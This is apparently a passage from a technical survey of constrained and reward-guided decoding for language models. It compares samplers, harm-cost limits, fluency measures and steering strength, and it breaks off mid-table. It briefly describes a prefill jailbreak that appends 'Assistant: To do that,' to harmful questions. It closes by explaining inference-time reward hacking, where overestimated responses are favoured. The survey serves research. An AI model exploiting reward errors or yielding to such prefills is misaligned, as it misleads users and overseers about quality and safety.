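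In the two-token example, sampling "ad" once shows that 90 percent of the probability after "a" is invalid, so the estimate for "a" falls to 0.1. Sampling "bd" lowers the estimate for "b" to 0.5, and once both have been sampled, the sampler is exact. But ASAp can become less accurate before it improves. If "bd" comes first, the estimate for "a" is still 1, so the chance of "a" rises from 80 to 89 percent and falls to the correct 44 percent only after "ad" is sampled.

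Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per method from Mistral-7B on each of 36 problems. A summary measure of the gap from the target fell from 2.26 with masking to 1.24 with ASAp for programs that manipulate strings, and from 1.85 to 0.80 for programs on bit vectors. The measure rose from 0.11 to 0.16 on six sentence-parsing problems. The effect on correctness varied widely. For one string problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking 12. For another, ASAp produced 69 and masking 363, because masking happened to favour the model's most likely output and ASAp converged slowly.

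ASAp's main weakness is that it converges slowly. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for scripts that test the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained samples were valid, so rejection sampling was too slow. After 100 samples, ASAp was further from the target distribution than masking was.

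They instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, as QAlign does, but start from a masked sample and apply the mask during every rewrite, so every response in the chain is valid. The acceptance rule compares each version's probability under the base model with its probability under masking, and the distribution moves steadily towards the target. In the two-token example, a chain that rewrites the whole response each time always accepts a move from "ad" to "bd" and accepts the reverse move one time in five. The share of "ad" falls from 80 percent to 67 percent after one step and 48 percent after five. On real software, testing programs that started from these samples reached more of the code than those that started from masked or ASAp samples.

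SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, moves the work from sampling to training. It draws 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar and labels each as valid or invalid. A small classifier then learns to predict validity from the parser's state and the candidate token, and the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. On average, SHIM's KL divergence from the target was four to five times lower than masking's and about ten times lower than ASAp's. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. However, the classifier needs valid examples, and at the success rate of the SQLite scripts, 1,000 completions would contain about four.

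### Sequential Monte Carlo with hard and soft rules

A population of partial responses can also correct the distortion and handle graded preferences at the same time. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) expresses every requirement as a potential, a non-negative number that multiplies the base model's probability of a response. A hard rule has a potential of 0 or 1, and a graded preference can have any non-negative value, such as exp(r/β).

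Checks that need little computation, such as checking tokens against a grammar, go into the mask. Checks that need more, such as running a half-written program on a test case, change the weights of the particles. To correct for masking, the algorithm also multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability the base model gave the allowed tokens at that step. In the two-token example, this total is 0.1 after "a" and 0.5 after "b". Drawing one response in proportion to these weights gives "ad" 69 percent of the time with two particles and 50 percent with ten. Masking alone gives "ad" 80 percent of the time, and its probability under the target distribution is 44 percent.

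Loula and colleagues ran tests with ten particles on four tasks, using a 70-billion-parameter model for data science and 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the other three. Compared with masking, the full method raised accuracy from 9 to 42 percent at writing formal goals for a planner, and from 56 to 62 percent at writing SQL database queries. For molecules, the drug-likeness score rose from 0.19 to 0.58. The data science task had no grammar, and accuracy there rose from the base model's 21 percent to 41 percent.

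Most of this gain came from the slower checks and from resampling. Correcting the weights alone left accuracy on planner goals at 8 percent and raised SQL accuracy to 60 percent. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias from masking may be less severe in these tasks than in ordinary prose. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

The method can also do worse than greedy decoding. *GrammarRL* (2026) applied it with ten particles to a task called Gloss, where it scored 0.236, compared with 0.339 for greedy decoding. A 1-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to write within the grammar scored about 0.55 in a single pass. The method may have scored poorly because checks on unfinished outputs removed particles that would have led to good outputs.

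### Checking fewer tokens

Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Specialised software makes this fast for grammars, but not for an arbitrary program that checks the text. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that draws a token from the base model and checks only that one. If the token fails, the decoder removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking, and the decoder typically checks only two or three tokens per step.

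This shortcut no longer reveals the share of probability on allowed tokens, which the particle weights require. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing to draw until they find a second valid token (which may be the same one again). The estimate is

(1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + total number of rejections)

After "a" in the two-token example, only "d" is valid. The sampler draws "c" first 90 percent of the time, and the estimate is then 0.1/2 = 0.05. Otherwise it draws "d" first, and the estimate is 0.5 if "c" comes up in the second search and 1 if it doesn't. The estimates average exactly 0.1, the true share, and being correct on average is enough for sequential Monte Carlo.

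On a task of matching complex text patterns, this way of drawing tokens took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking, with about the same accuracy. The table shows how adding particles affected results on three other tasks, all with 8-billion-parameter models.

| Method | JSON | SQL | Planner goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% (2.4 s) | 53% (0.8 s) | 3% (1.1 s) |
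| Invalid tokens removed, no correction | 78% (3.8 s) | 57% (1.1 s) | 18% (0.8 s) |
| 10 full responses, invalid ones discarded | 85% (6.2 s) | 60% (2.8 s) | 21% (4.6 s) |
| Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, 5 particles | 90% (10.5 s) | 61% (5.3 s) | 53% (2.6 s) |

The method clearly pays off for planner goals. On SQL, discarding invalid responses from ten attempts was about as accurate in half the time.

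The JSON results also show that imposing a hard rule may not guarantee valid output. Each file had to match a schema, which lists the required fields and their types, but the checker could detect only some violations before the file was complete. A decoder can therefore reach a point from which no valid ending exists. Using particles makes this less likely, and VGB can delete tokens to escape, but only an exact check at every prefix prevents it.

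### Guaranteed plans

A robot plan can be correctly formatted and still fail, for example if it tells the robot to put a plate in a closed dishwasher. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules about both the format and the scene with finite automata, which are sets of states with permitted moves between them. One automaton reads tokens and checks the format. The other reads whole actions and tracks the scene, such as whether the dishwasher is open and whether the robot is holding something. A single automaton for both would need about 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory, while the two separate ones need 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

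Meta-Ctrl also estimates V, the probability that the rest of the plan will satisfy the rules. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model simple enough to compute this probability exactly. The estimate is zero wherever no valid completion exists, so the guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, and errors affect only which valid plan is chosen. The decoder always picks the highest-scoring token, so it doesn't sample from the conditional distribution.

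The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 342 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator.

| Method | Goal achieved | Plan ran to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Masking for format only | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Search through the rules, no language model | 83.8% | 93.1% |
| Masking for format and actions | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| Meta-Ctrl, all continuations weighted equally | 90.7% | 97.7% |
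| Meta-Ctrl, trained estimate | 90.4% | 97.7% |

With format rules alone, the model wrote very short plans that ran without error and achieved nothing. In a related test that asked for subgoals, its entire answer to "turn on light" was that the character should be next to the light. Most of the improvement came from adding the rules about actions, since even a search without a language model achieved 84 percent of the goals. Looking ahead added about 9 points over masking with the same rules, but training the estimate on the base model's own text did not improve goal success here.

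Constrained decoding took 20.6 milliseconds per token, compared with 20.9 without constraints. Building the automata added about 3 seconds per task, roughly the time needed to write 145 tokens. On a real robot arm, all 60 constrained plans across three tasks were valid, compared with 3 of the unconstrained model's 60. Of the constrained plans, 51 succeeded, and the other 9 failed because of errors in perception or grasping.

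The guarantee covers the rules as written, and on a robot it depends on what the cameras detect. In BEHAVIOR, a second simulator whose prompts don't describe what each object can do, the rules wrongly rejected 17 percent of the benchmark's own reference plans. When the rules make a task impossible, the decoder enforces only the format. Plans in BEHAVIOR ran to the end 89 percent of the time, but only 34 percent achieved the goal.

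### Setting a limit on average cost

Harmful responses can rarely be defined by a formal grammar, so developers usually train a cost model that scores how harmful a response is. The simplest approach is to multiply the cost by a weight λ, subtract it from the reward, and adjust λ by hand. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, adds a condition to the RLHF objective that the average cost must not exceed a limit τ, which the developer chooses, and calculates λ from τ.

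For any fixed λ, the best distribution is the usual tilted one with r − λc in place of the reward, where c is the cost. The correct λ is the one that minimises

g(λ) = β · average of log Z_λ(x) over prompts + λτ

Here Z_λ(x) is the normalising constant for the reward r − λc. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost, so if the average cost is above the limit τ, the slope is negative and λ must rise. The average cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search finds the right λ. If the average cost is within the limit without a penalty, λ is zero.

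Suppose the two-token example keeps its reward for ending in "d", but a response that begins with "b" now has a cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 0.2. Without a penalty, 41 percent of responses under π\* begin with "b". Setting λ to 0.465, so that each unit of cost cancels 0.465 units of reward, lowers this to 20 percent and reduces the average reward from 0.664 to 0.58. Some responses still begin with "b" because the limit applies only to the average.

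Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on models with 3 billion parameters, using 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. With best-of-20, the average cost stayed below every limit that the Llama model could meet. Tightening the limit became very expensive near the end of that range. The required λ was 0.6 for a limit of −4, 1.7 for −4.25 and 17.4 for −4.5, and no λ was large enough for −5. (The zero point of the cost score is arbitrary.)

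On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 with the calculated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other decoding methods, according to separate reward and cost models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of limit, did best overall. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers instead, changing λ made little difference to best-of-20's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That explanation is plausible, but the answers themselves may also have hardly changed.

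The theory behind LARA guarantees less than these results suggest. The limit holds exactly for the tilted distribution, but best-of-N samples from a different one. For token-level steering, Chittepu and colleagues call λ a heuristic, and the scoring models rated the three token-level methods they tested as less helpful than the unsteered Llama model. They also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. Even if rewards, costs and λ are all at most 1 in absolute value and β is 1, the bound requires about ten million responses per prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why calibration with 20 responses worked in practice.

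The result also depends on the calibration prompts. If users ask more dangerous questions than those prompts contain, the average cost can exceed the limit. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data and used a value near the top of the resulting range.

### Whether a learned harm score can be a hard rule

A decoder can enforce a hard rule on a learned harm score by rejecting every response that scores above a threshold. Harmful responses can still pass, because the model that produces the score makes mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of the base model's answers are harmful, and the filter catches 99 percent of them while wrongly rejecting 2 percent of harmless answers. About one in 1,900 of the answers that pass is harmful. A stricter threshold lowers that fraction but rejects more harmless answers.

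The objection is therefore correct about harm itself, but a filter can still make each output very likely to comply. To test whether it does, people can check randomly chosen answers. If they find none harmful among 3,000, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 answers is harmful. This figure holds only for prompts similar to those tested, and attackers look for prompts on which the filter fails.

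Parts of a safety policy can also be exact rules. A clinic could require its assistant to name only doses from an approved table, and a grammar can enforce that in every output. The model would still have to choose the right dose for each patient.

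## Fluency, and the price of meeting a constraint

According to *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), earlier work repeatedly found that enforcing a sentiment, a style or a set of keywords more strongly made text repetitive or caused its meaning to drift. Some of this loss of quality follows from the constraint itself, so no decoder can avoid it. The rest comes from a poor sampler, poor scores or a poor prompt.

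### How researchers measure fluency

Fluent text is grammatical, reads naturally and makes sense from one sentence to the next. No single metric measures all three, and every common metric scores some kinds of bad text highly.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · sum of log p(token | prefix) )

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Researchers treat text with lower perplexity as more fluent. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which tests reward-guided decoding, computes perplexity with a separate language model. But repetition also lowers perplexity, because once a response has repeated a sentence several times, a language model can predict the next repetition almost with certainty. If each token has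 a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is about 1.05, far lower than that of good prose.

KL divergence compares whole distributions. It is related to perplexity by

KL(π‖π_ref) = average of −log π_ref(y) under π − entropy of π

The first term measures how improbable the steered text is under the base model, and the entropy measures how varied the steered text is. In the two-token example, a decoder that always writes "ac" has a perplexity of 1.18 under the base model, compared with 1.57 for the base model's own samples. The decoder is still 0.33 nats from the base model because its output has no variety.

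A low KL divergence from the base model does not guarantee good text, because the base model itself may write badly. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the unsteered output of several models. Unsteered output has zero KL divergence from the base model by definition. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 base model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, about a fifth of its three-word sequences were repetitions. When asked for help with hacking a company, it wrote five paragraphs that kept repeating that an assistant helps humans with their tasks.

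Diversity scores measure repetition directly. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* divides the number of distinct pairs of adjacent words by the total number of pairs. Nonsense can score well on this measure. For example, the phrase "Banana elephant purple", which Hu and colleagues inserted into responses to test their scorer, contains no repeated pair.

"Coherence" refers to several measures. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity between neighbouring sentences. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) instead compares the response's embedding with the prompt's. Repeating one sentence gives a perfect score on the first measure, and copying the prompt gives a perfect score on the second.

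Human readers notice all these faults, though their ratings are noisy and expensive. Language models are cheaper judges but can miss errors that people see, as happened in the summarisation test below.

### The argument for a trade-off

The claim that constraints cost fluency rests on three premises:

1. Meeting a constraint more often means raising the average reward above that of the base model.
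2. A higher average reward requires a greater distance from the base model.
3. Text from a more distant distribution is less fluent.

The first premise is true by definition if the reward measures compliance. The second is a theorem about the best possible sampler. The third is an empirical claim, and much of the evidence contradicts its general form.

### The reward–KL curve

No distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model as π\* has a higher average reward, because such a distribution would also score higher on the objective J, which π\* maximises. Lowering β raises both the average reward of π\* and its KL divergence from the base model.

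Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain in average reward:

gain = β · [ KL(π\*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π\*) ]

The proof starts from the logarithm of π\*/π_ref, which is r/β − log Z. Its average under π\* is the first divergence, and its average under π_ref is minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z, so the sum of the two divergences equals the gain in average reward divided by β. In the two-token example with β = 0.455, the divergences are 0.567 and 0.496 nats. Their sum times β is 0.484, which is the rise in average reward from 0.18 to 0.664.

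Each additional point of reward adds more KL divergence from the original model than the last. In the example, raising the share of responses that end in "d" from 18 to 37 percent adds 0.10 nats. The next 29 percentage points add 0.46 nats, and the 31 after that add 0.97. At any point on the curve, a small increase in reward adds 1/β nats per unit of reward.

Earlier work described the gain in reward as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and a later proof showed that this is an upper bound for rewards without extreme outliers. The exact formula gives the same square-root relationship when steering is weak, because both divergences are then close to the variance of the reward divided by 2β². This may partly explain the square-root pattern in the 2022 RLHF experiment by Bai and colleagues. With stronger steering, the relationship depends on the whole distribution of rewards.

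Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the curve before steering or training anything. The gain equals the covariance, over the base model's responses, between the reward and exp(r/β)/Z, so it can be estimated from a sample of scored responses. The estimate is least reliable where steering is strongest, and an estimate from n responses can't extend beyond log n nats, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses.

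On a safety dataset and on the TL;DR summaries, best-of-N came close to this estimated limit. PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, gained substantially less reward at the same KL divergence. A fine-tuned model can therefore also move further from the base model than it needs to for the reward it gains.

### The minimum price of a hard rule

Suppose the base model obeys a rule with probability p. Conditioning on the rule divides the probability of every response that obeys it by p, so a decoder π that always obeys the rule satisfies

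KL(π‖π_ref) = −ln p + KL(π‖π_ref conditioned on the rule)

The first term is the minimum divergence from the base model needed to satisfy the rule, and it depends only on the model and the rule. The second term measures how far the decoder's output distribution is from the correct conditional distribution, and it is zero only for an exact sampler.

In the two-token example, the base model ends 18 percent of its responses in "d", so the minimum price of that rule is −ln 0.18, or 1.715 nats. Masking writes "ad" 80 percent of the time and "bd" 20 percent of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is

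0.8 · ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 1.981 nats

Both samplers comply every time. The additional 0.266 nats come from the way masking samples, and they buy no extra compliance.

The same split works for graded rewards. If a sampler has the same average reward as some tilted distribution, its KL divergence from the base model exceeds the tilted distribution's by the KL divergence between the sampler and the tilted distribution. For example, when the prefix score ignores the first token, token-level steering ends 58 percent of responses in "d" and is 0.482 nats from the base model. A tilted distribution with the same share is 0.398 nats away, so the poor prefix score adds 0.084 nats.

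The minimum KL divergence from the original model needed to always meet a constraint varies between tasks. It is about 7.4 nats for the 32-token story without the letter "e", which Qwen2.5-0.5B produced in 6 of 10,000 samples, and about 5.5 nats for the SQLite scripts, where 2 of 500 samples were valid.

### Does distance make text worse?

A distribution can be far from the model's original one and still produce fluent text. Suppose a model answers English questions in French once in 10,000 attempts. Requiring French then moves the distribution at least 9.2 nats from the original, but the French answers may read as well as the English ones. That minimum distance reflects only how rarely the model would have chosen French.

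Moving away from a poor base model can also improve the text. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the general answers of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 base model at 3.99 out of 10 without steering and 6.09 with token-level steering at every step.

The distance still matters because it limits the possible damage to fluency. Suppose 1 percent of the base model's responses are garbled. An exact sampler for a rule with probability p can write garbled text at most 1/p percent of the time, and it reaches that limit if every garbled response obeys the rule. For a p of 0.18, the limit is 5.6 percent. Masking makes "ad" ten times as probable as the base model does, so its limit is 10 percent. For the story without "e", the formula gives a limit above 100 percent, which rules nothing out. If 3 of the 6 successes in 10,000 attempts were nonsense, half of an exact sampler's stories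 would be nonsense.

The third premise is therefore too broad. A hard rule makes an exact sampler less fluent only if the responses that obey the rule are, on average, less fluent than those that break it. This is likely if the rule bans the letter "e", but unlikely if it only specifies which language to respond in.

### Length limits on summaries

*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Its method, decoding-time alignment, works like the greedy version of ARGS, except that the model first continues each candidate token for up to 32 tokens and the decoder scores the longer text. This lookahead lets the decoder apply rules that it can't check on a fragment, but it makes decoding slow.

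One task was to summarise a news article in 10 words or fewer. The test used 176 articles for which a person had written a summary that short, so the limit was achievable. DeAL considered five tokens per step. Human annotators judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its relevance and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Method | Within the limit | Faithful | Relevance | Coherence |
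|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | Request in the prompt | 0.16 | 0.79 | 4.21 | 4.72 |
| Falcon-7B | Steering alone | 0.44 | 0.48 | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| Falcon-7B | Both | 0.73 | 0.72 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
| MPT-7B | Request in the prompt | 0.03 | 0.86 | 4.66 | 4.93 |
| MPT-7B | Steering alone | 0.53 | 0.79 | 4.34 | 4.83 |
| MPT-7B | Both | 0.53 | 0.86 | 4.31 | 4.97 |

Between the first two Falcon rows, compliance rises from 0.16 to 0.44 and faithfulness falls from 0.79 to 0.48, but these changes can't be attributed to steering alone because only the first row's prompt mentions the limit. With the request in the prompt, steering raised compliance to 0.73, and faithfulness was 0.72. Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of faithfulness, relevance or coherence for either model when they added steering to the request, although a test of this size could miss a small loss.

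They attribute the poor result of steering alone to the candidates. Without the request, the models tend to write long summaries, and the five most probable tokens rarely lead to a good short one, so the decoder has to choose among bad options. With the request, the candidates include better openings.

The prompt does not change the minimum distance from the unprompted model needed to meet the rule. It helps because it shifts the model to a distribution in which short, accurate summaries are more common. The prompted model can be far from the unprompted one and still write well, which is further evidence against the third premise.

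Relevance fell slightly for both models when steering made more summaries short. Huang and colleagues expected this, because a shorter summary is more likely to omit something important. Some of that loss would occur with any decoder.

Agreement between the human annotators and ChatGPT was very low, at 0.127 for Falcon and 0.115 for MPT, where 1 is perfect agreement. ChatGPT rated all the summaries as highly factual, so an evaluation that relied on its ratings would have missed the fall in faithfulness.

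### Keywords, helpfulness and harmlessness

Huang and colleagues also asked the models to write a sentence containing three to five given words. Every prompt included this request, and DeAL considered ten tokens per step. DeAL raised the share of sentences with all the words from 62 to 80 percent for Falcon-7B, from 71 to 85 percent for MPT-7B and from 30 to 51 percent for the weaker Dolly-v2-3B. The average share of words included also rose, from 88 to 94 percent for Falcon, from 91 to 96 percent for MPT and from 65 to 79 percent for Dolly. Huang and colleagues saw no grammatical problems in the sentences, so they reported no fluency scores. This suggests that meeting the constraint did little harm to fluency, but they didn't measure the effect.

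They trained 125-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF and used them to steer MPT-7B. Annotators judged the responses to HH-RLHF prompts and to HarmfulQ, a set of malicious questions. The two numbers in a mixture are the weights on the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards.

| Method | Harmless (HarmfulQ) | Harmless (HH-RLHF) | Helpful (HH-RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
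| No steering | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Harmlessness reward only | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mixture, 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Mixture, 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Mixture, 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| One reward trained on both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Rewarding harmlessness alone made the model less helpful than it was without steering, and shifting the weights toward one quality reduced the other. But the single reward model trained on both kinds of comparison did better than the equal mixture on all three tests, so much of the apparent conflict came from how the rewards were combined. Nearly all the shares are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 prompts per test and a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

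With Dolly-v2-3B and the combined reward, steering made 83 percent of responses to HarmfulQ harmless and 53 percent of responses to ordinary requests helpful. RLHF with the same reward made 80 percent harmless and 70 percent helpful. Steering the RLHF model raised harmlessness to 93 percent and left helpfulness at 70 percent.

### Guidance strength in diffusion models

DeAL compares a few settings, but a trade-off is easier to see when researchers vary the steering strength in small steps. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, August 2026) does this for masked diffusion language models. These models start with every position of the response blank and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right.

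The diffusion model's steering method, classifier-free guidance, uses no reward. It runs the model with and without the prompt and adds w times the difference between the two sets of logits to the prompted ones. SyRuP makes a similar comparison between two system prompts in an ordinary language model. But the diffusion model's guidance acts on many blank positions at once and has no value function, so its results can't be used to predict how reward-guided decoding will perform.

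The experiments used LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, to generate 64-token responses, and GPT-2 to measure their perplexity. The table shows three of the tasks.

| Task and measure | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: perplexity | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 132 |
| Sentiment: success | 59% | 67% | 65% | 64% | 58% |
| Five keywords: perplexity | 38 | 30 | 36 | 50 | 110 |
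| Five keywords: success | 32% | 65% | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Length: perplexity | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 1,364 |
| Length: success | 33% | 88% | 79% | 81% | 57% |

Perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5 on all seven tasks where it was measured. At a weight of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times as high. Weak guidance improved both compliance and perplexity. Strong guidance made perplexity much worse, usually without improving compliance further. GPT-2 also assigns lower perplexity to predictable wording, so part of the initial fall may reflect plainer text.

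Zhou and colleagues also looked for the earliest point at which they could turn guidance off without losing compliance. Turning it off there lowered perplexity on 11 of the 12 tasks where such a point existed for some prompts. Across all prompts, compliance stayed within their margin of 3 percentage points on all 13 tasks. Guidance after that point had therefore made the text less fluent while barely improving compliance. The search needed dozens of trial completions at each of seven points in a response, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for fast decoding.

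The results also show that compliance scores can rise while the text gets worse. When the guided model filled in 16 positions at once, its text deteriorated, but success on the rule "use no commas", which broken text can easily satisfy, rose from 80 to 99 percent.

Other diffusion studies report both small and large side effects from guidance. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026), stronger guidance raised the share of valid JSON from 30.4 to 68.4 percent, while a fluency score fell only from 39.4 to 35.8. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) describes a collapse in variety when guidance in discrete diffusion models becomes very strong. It proposes that this happens because guidance raises probabilities to a high power, which makes already likely outputs even more likely.

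### Sweeps on autoregressive models

The closest comparison for reward-guided decoding comes from Hu and colleagues, who steered models that write from left to right. When they steered every token, raising the weight on the reward did not consistently help, and it clearly lowered the general-instruction scores of Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Steering only the tokens where the base model was uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, let them use larger weights and get better results.

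At the default weight, GPT-4o rated the general answers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model at 7.17 without steering, 7.18 with steering at every token and 7.69 with selective steering. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the ratings were 6.66, 6.89 and 6.97, in the same order. The samples contained 100 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that steering every token adds noise from the scorer at positions where the model already gave a good word high probability.

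The quality of the scores used for steering had a much larger effect. On general instructions, a separate reward model gave the unsteered 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 an average score of 1.81. Steering every token with ARGS lowered this to −9.57, while steering with Hu and colleagues' prefix scorer raised it to 5.53. On harmful requests, ARGS improved the score from −6.47 to −3.51, and the prefix scorer raised it to 16.25. The prefix scorer improved both results, so steering toward harmlessness does not have to reduce general quality. The reward model used as the judge came from the same family as those used to train the prefix scorer, which may have exaggerated the scorer's advantage.

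*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) shifts token probabilities away from those of a weaker reference, and explains why the useful range of strengths for this shift can be narrow. When a model only scored multiple-choice answers, accuracy peaked at a strength of about 0.5. When it wrote its answers, the useful range was 0.2 to 0.3, because early shifts changed the text on which later tokens depended. Reducing the strength wherever the most probable token had a clear lead kept results above the baseline, even with maximum strengths between 0.5 and 1.

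Most recent sweeps use activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal states. This method isn't designed to sample from π\*, and its strengths aren't comparable between studies, but fluency repeatedly falls at high strengths. On Qwen2.5-7B, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that more strength usually expressed the wanted concept more clearly, but fluency and instruction-following fell beyond a moderate level. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that perplexity rose little at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 but a lot from 0.8 upwards.

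The decline can be abrupt. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence threshold at a steering strength of 1. Only 63 passed at a strength of 3, and 4 at a strength of 5. Standard tests don't always detect this collapse. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that on Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity only partly tracked the loss of coherence, and IFEval, a test of instruction-following, missed its early stages.

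More selective intervention also helps. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B lost coherence at high strengths, while two more targeted methods disturbed the model's internal states much less. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model from the start with a separate channel for steering signals. It responded to those signals more strongly than comparable models responded to prompts or activation steering, without losing fluency.

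### Telling the two kinds of loss apart

For a hard rule, a developer can test whether the loss of fluency is avoidable by drawing unsteered responses, keeping those that satisfy the rule and having people rate them. These are exact samples from the conditional distribution, so they show how fluent an ideal decoder's output would be. If they read well and the steered responses don't, the decoder is causing the loss. Better prefix scores, resampling or backtracking may then help. VGB, which backtracks, produced more coherent stories without the letter "e" than masking did. The test is practical only if the base model satisfies the rule often enough. For that story task, getting 50 usable samples would take about 80,000 attempts.

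If the model's compliant responses are poor, a better sampler won't improve them. The developer then has to relax the rule or change what the model is likely to write, by improving the prompt or the base model. A prompt that raises compliance from 0.06 percent to 6 percent lowers the minimum KL divergence needed to meet the constraint, now measured from the prompted model, from 7.4 to 2.8 nats. The length-limited summaries suggest how much prompting can achieve, although MPT-7B complied equally often with and without the request once DeAL was steering it.

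Prompts are less dependable when users work against them. Huang and colleagues added the words "Assistant: To do that," to the end of harmful questions so that the model would continue as if it had agreed to help. A safety prompt raised the share of harmless responses only from 17 to 20 percent, while steering raised it to 73 percent. A developer who expects such attacks may have to steer more strongly and accept some loss of quality.

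## When a high reward is not a good answer

The case for replacing fine-tuning with steered decoding depends on the reward measuring what people want from a response. A reward model can only estimate this from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. Steering raises the measured reward, but beyond a certain strength it can lower the true reward, the quality the score is supposed to measure.

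### Two ways to steer too hard

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues distinguish over-steering, where the text degenerates and even the measured reward falls, from over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while independent judges like the responses less.

Over-steering and over-optimisation have different causes. Stronger steering never lowers the average measured reward of π\*, so over-steering comes from the decoder, where a large weight on inaccurate prefix scores overwhelms the base model's probabilities. Over-optimisation would occur even with a perfect sampler, because the error is in the reward itself.

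Wang and colleagues ran into the first problem when they used controlled decoding to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The average reward dropped noticeably even at low steering strengths. Training the prefix scorer on a different reward model made the results more stable, but the best gain was only 0.06 points, and doubling the training data didn't help. They suspect the scorer generalised poorly to new prompts.

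A developer can detect over-steering from the measured reward alone. Detecting over-optimisation requires a separate measure of quality.

### Why overestimated responses gain the most

If the reward model overestimates a response by e points, the response's weight in π\* is too large by a factor of exp(e/β). Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. Suppose a group of equally good responses has scores that are 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal probability. At a β of 1, the errors multiply the weights of the overestimated responses by 2.72 and those of the underestimated ones by 0.37. As a result, 88 percent of the samples from this group under π\* have scores that are too high, and the average error is +0.76 instead of zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions,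 where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

Rare but large errors can do more damage. Suppose 90 percent of the base model's responses are ordinary, with a reward of 1, and 9.9 percent are good, with a reward of 2. The other 0.1 percent are flawed, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them at 5.

| β | Share of flawed responses | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
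|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
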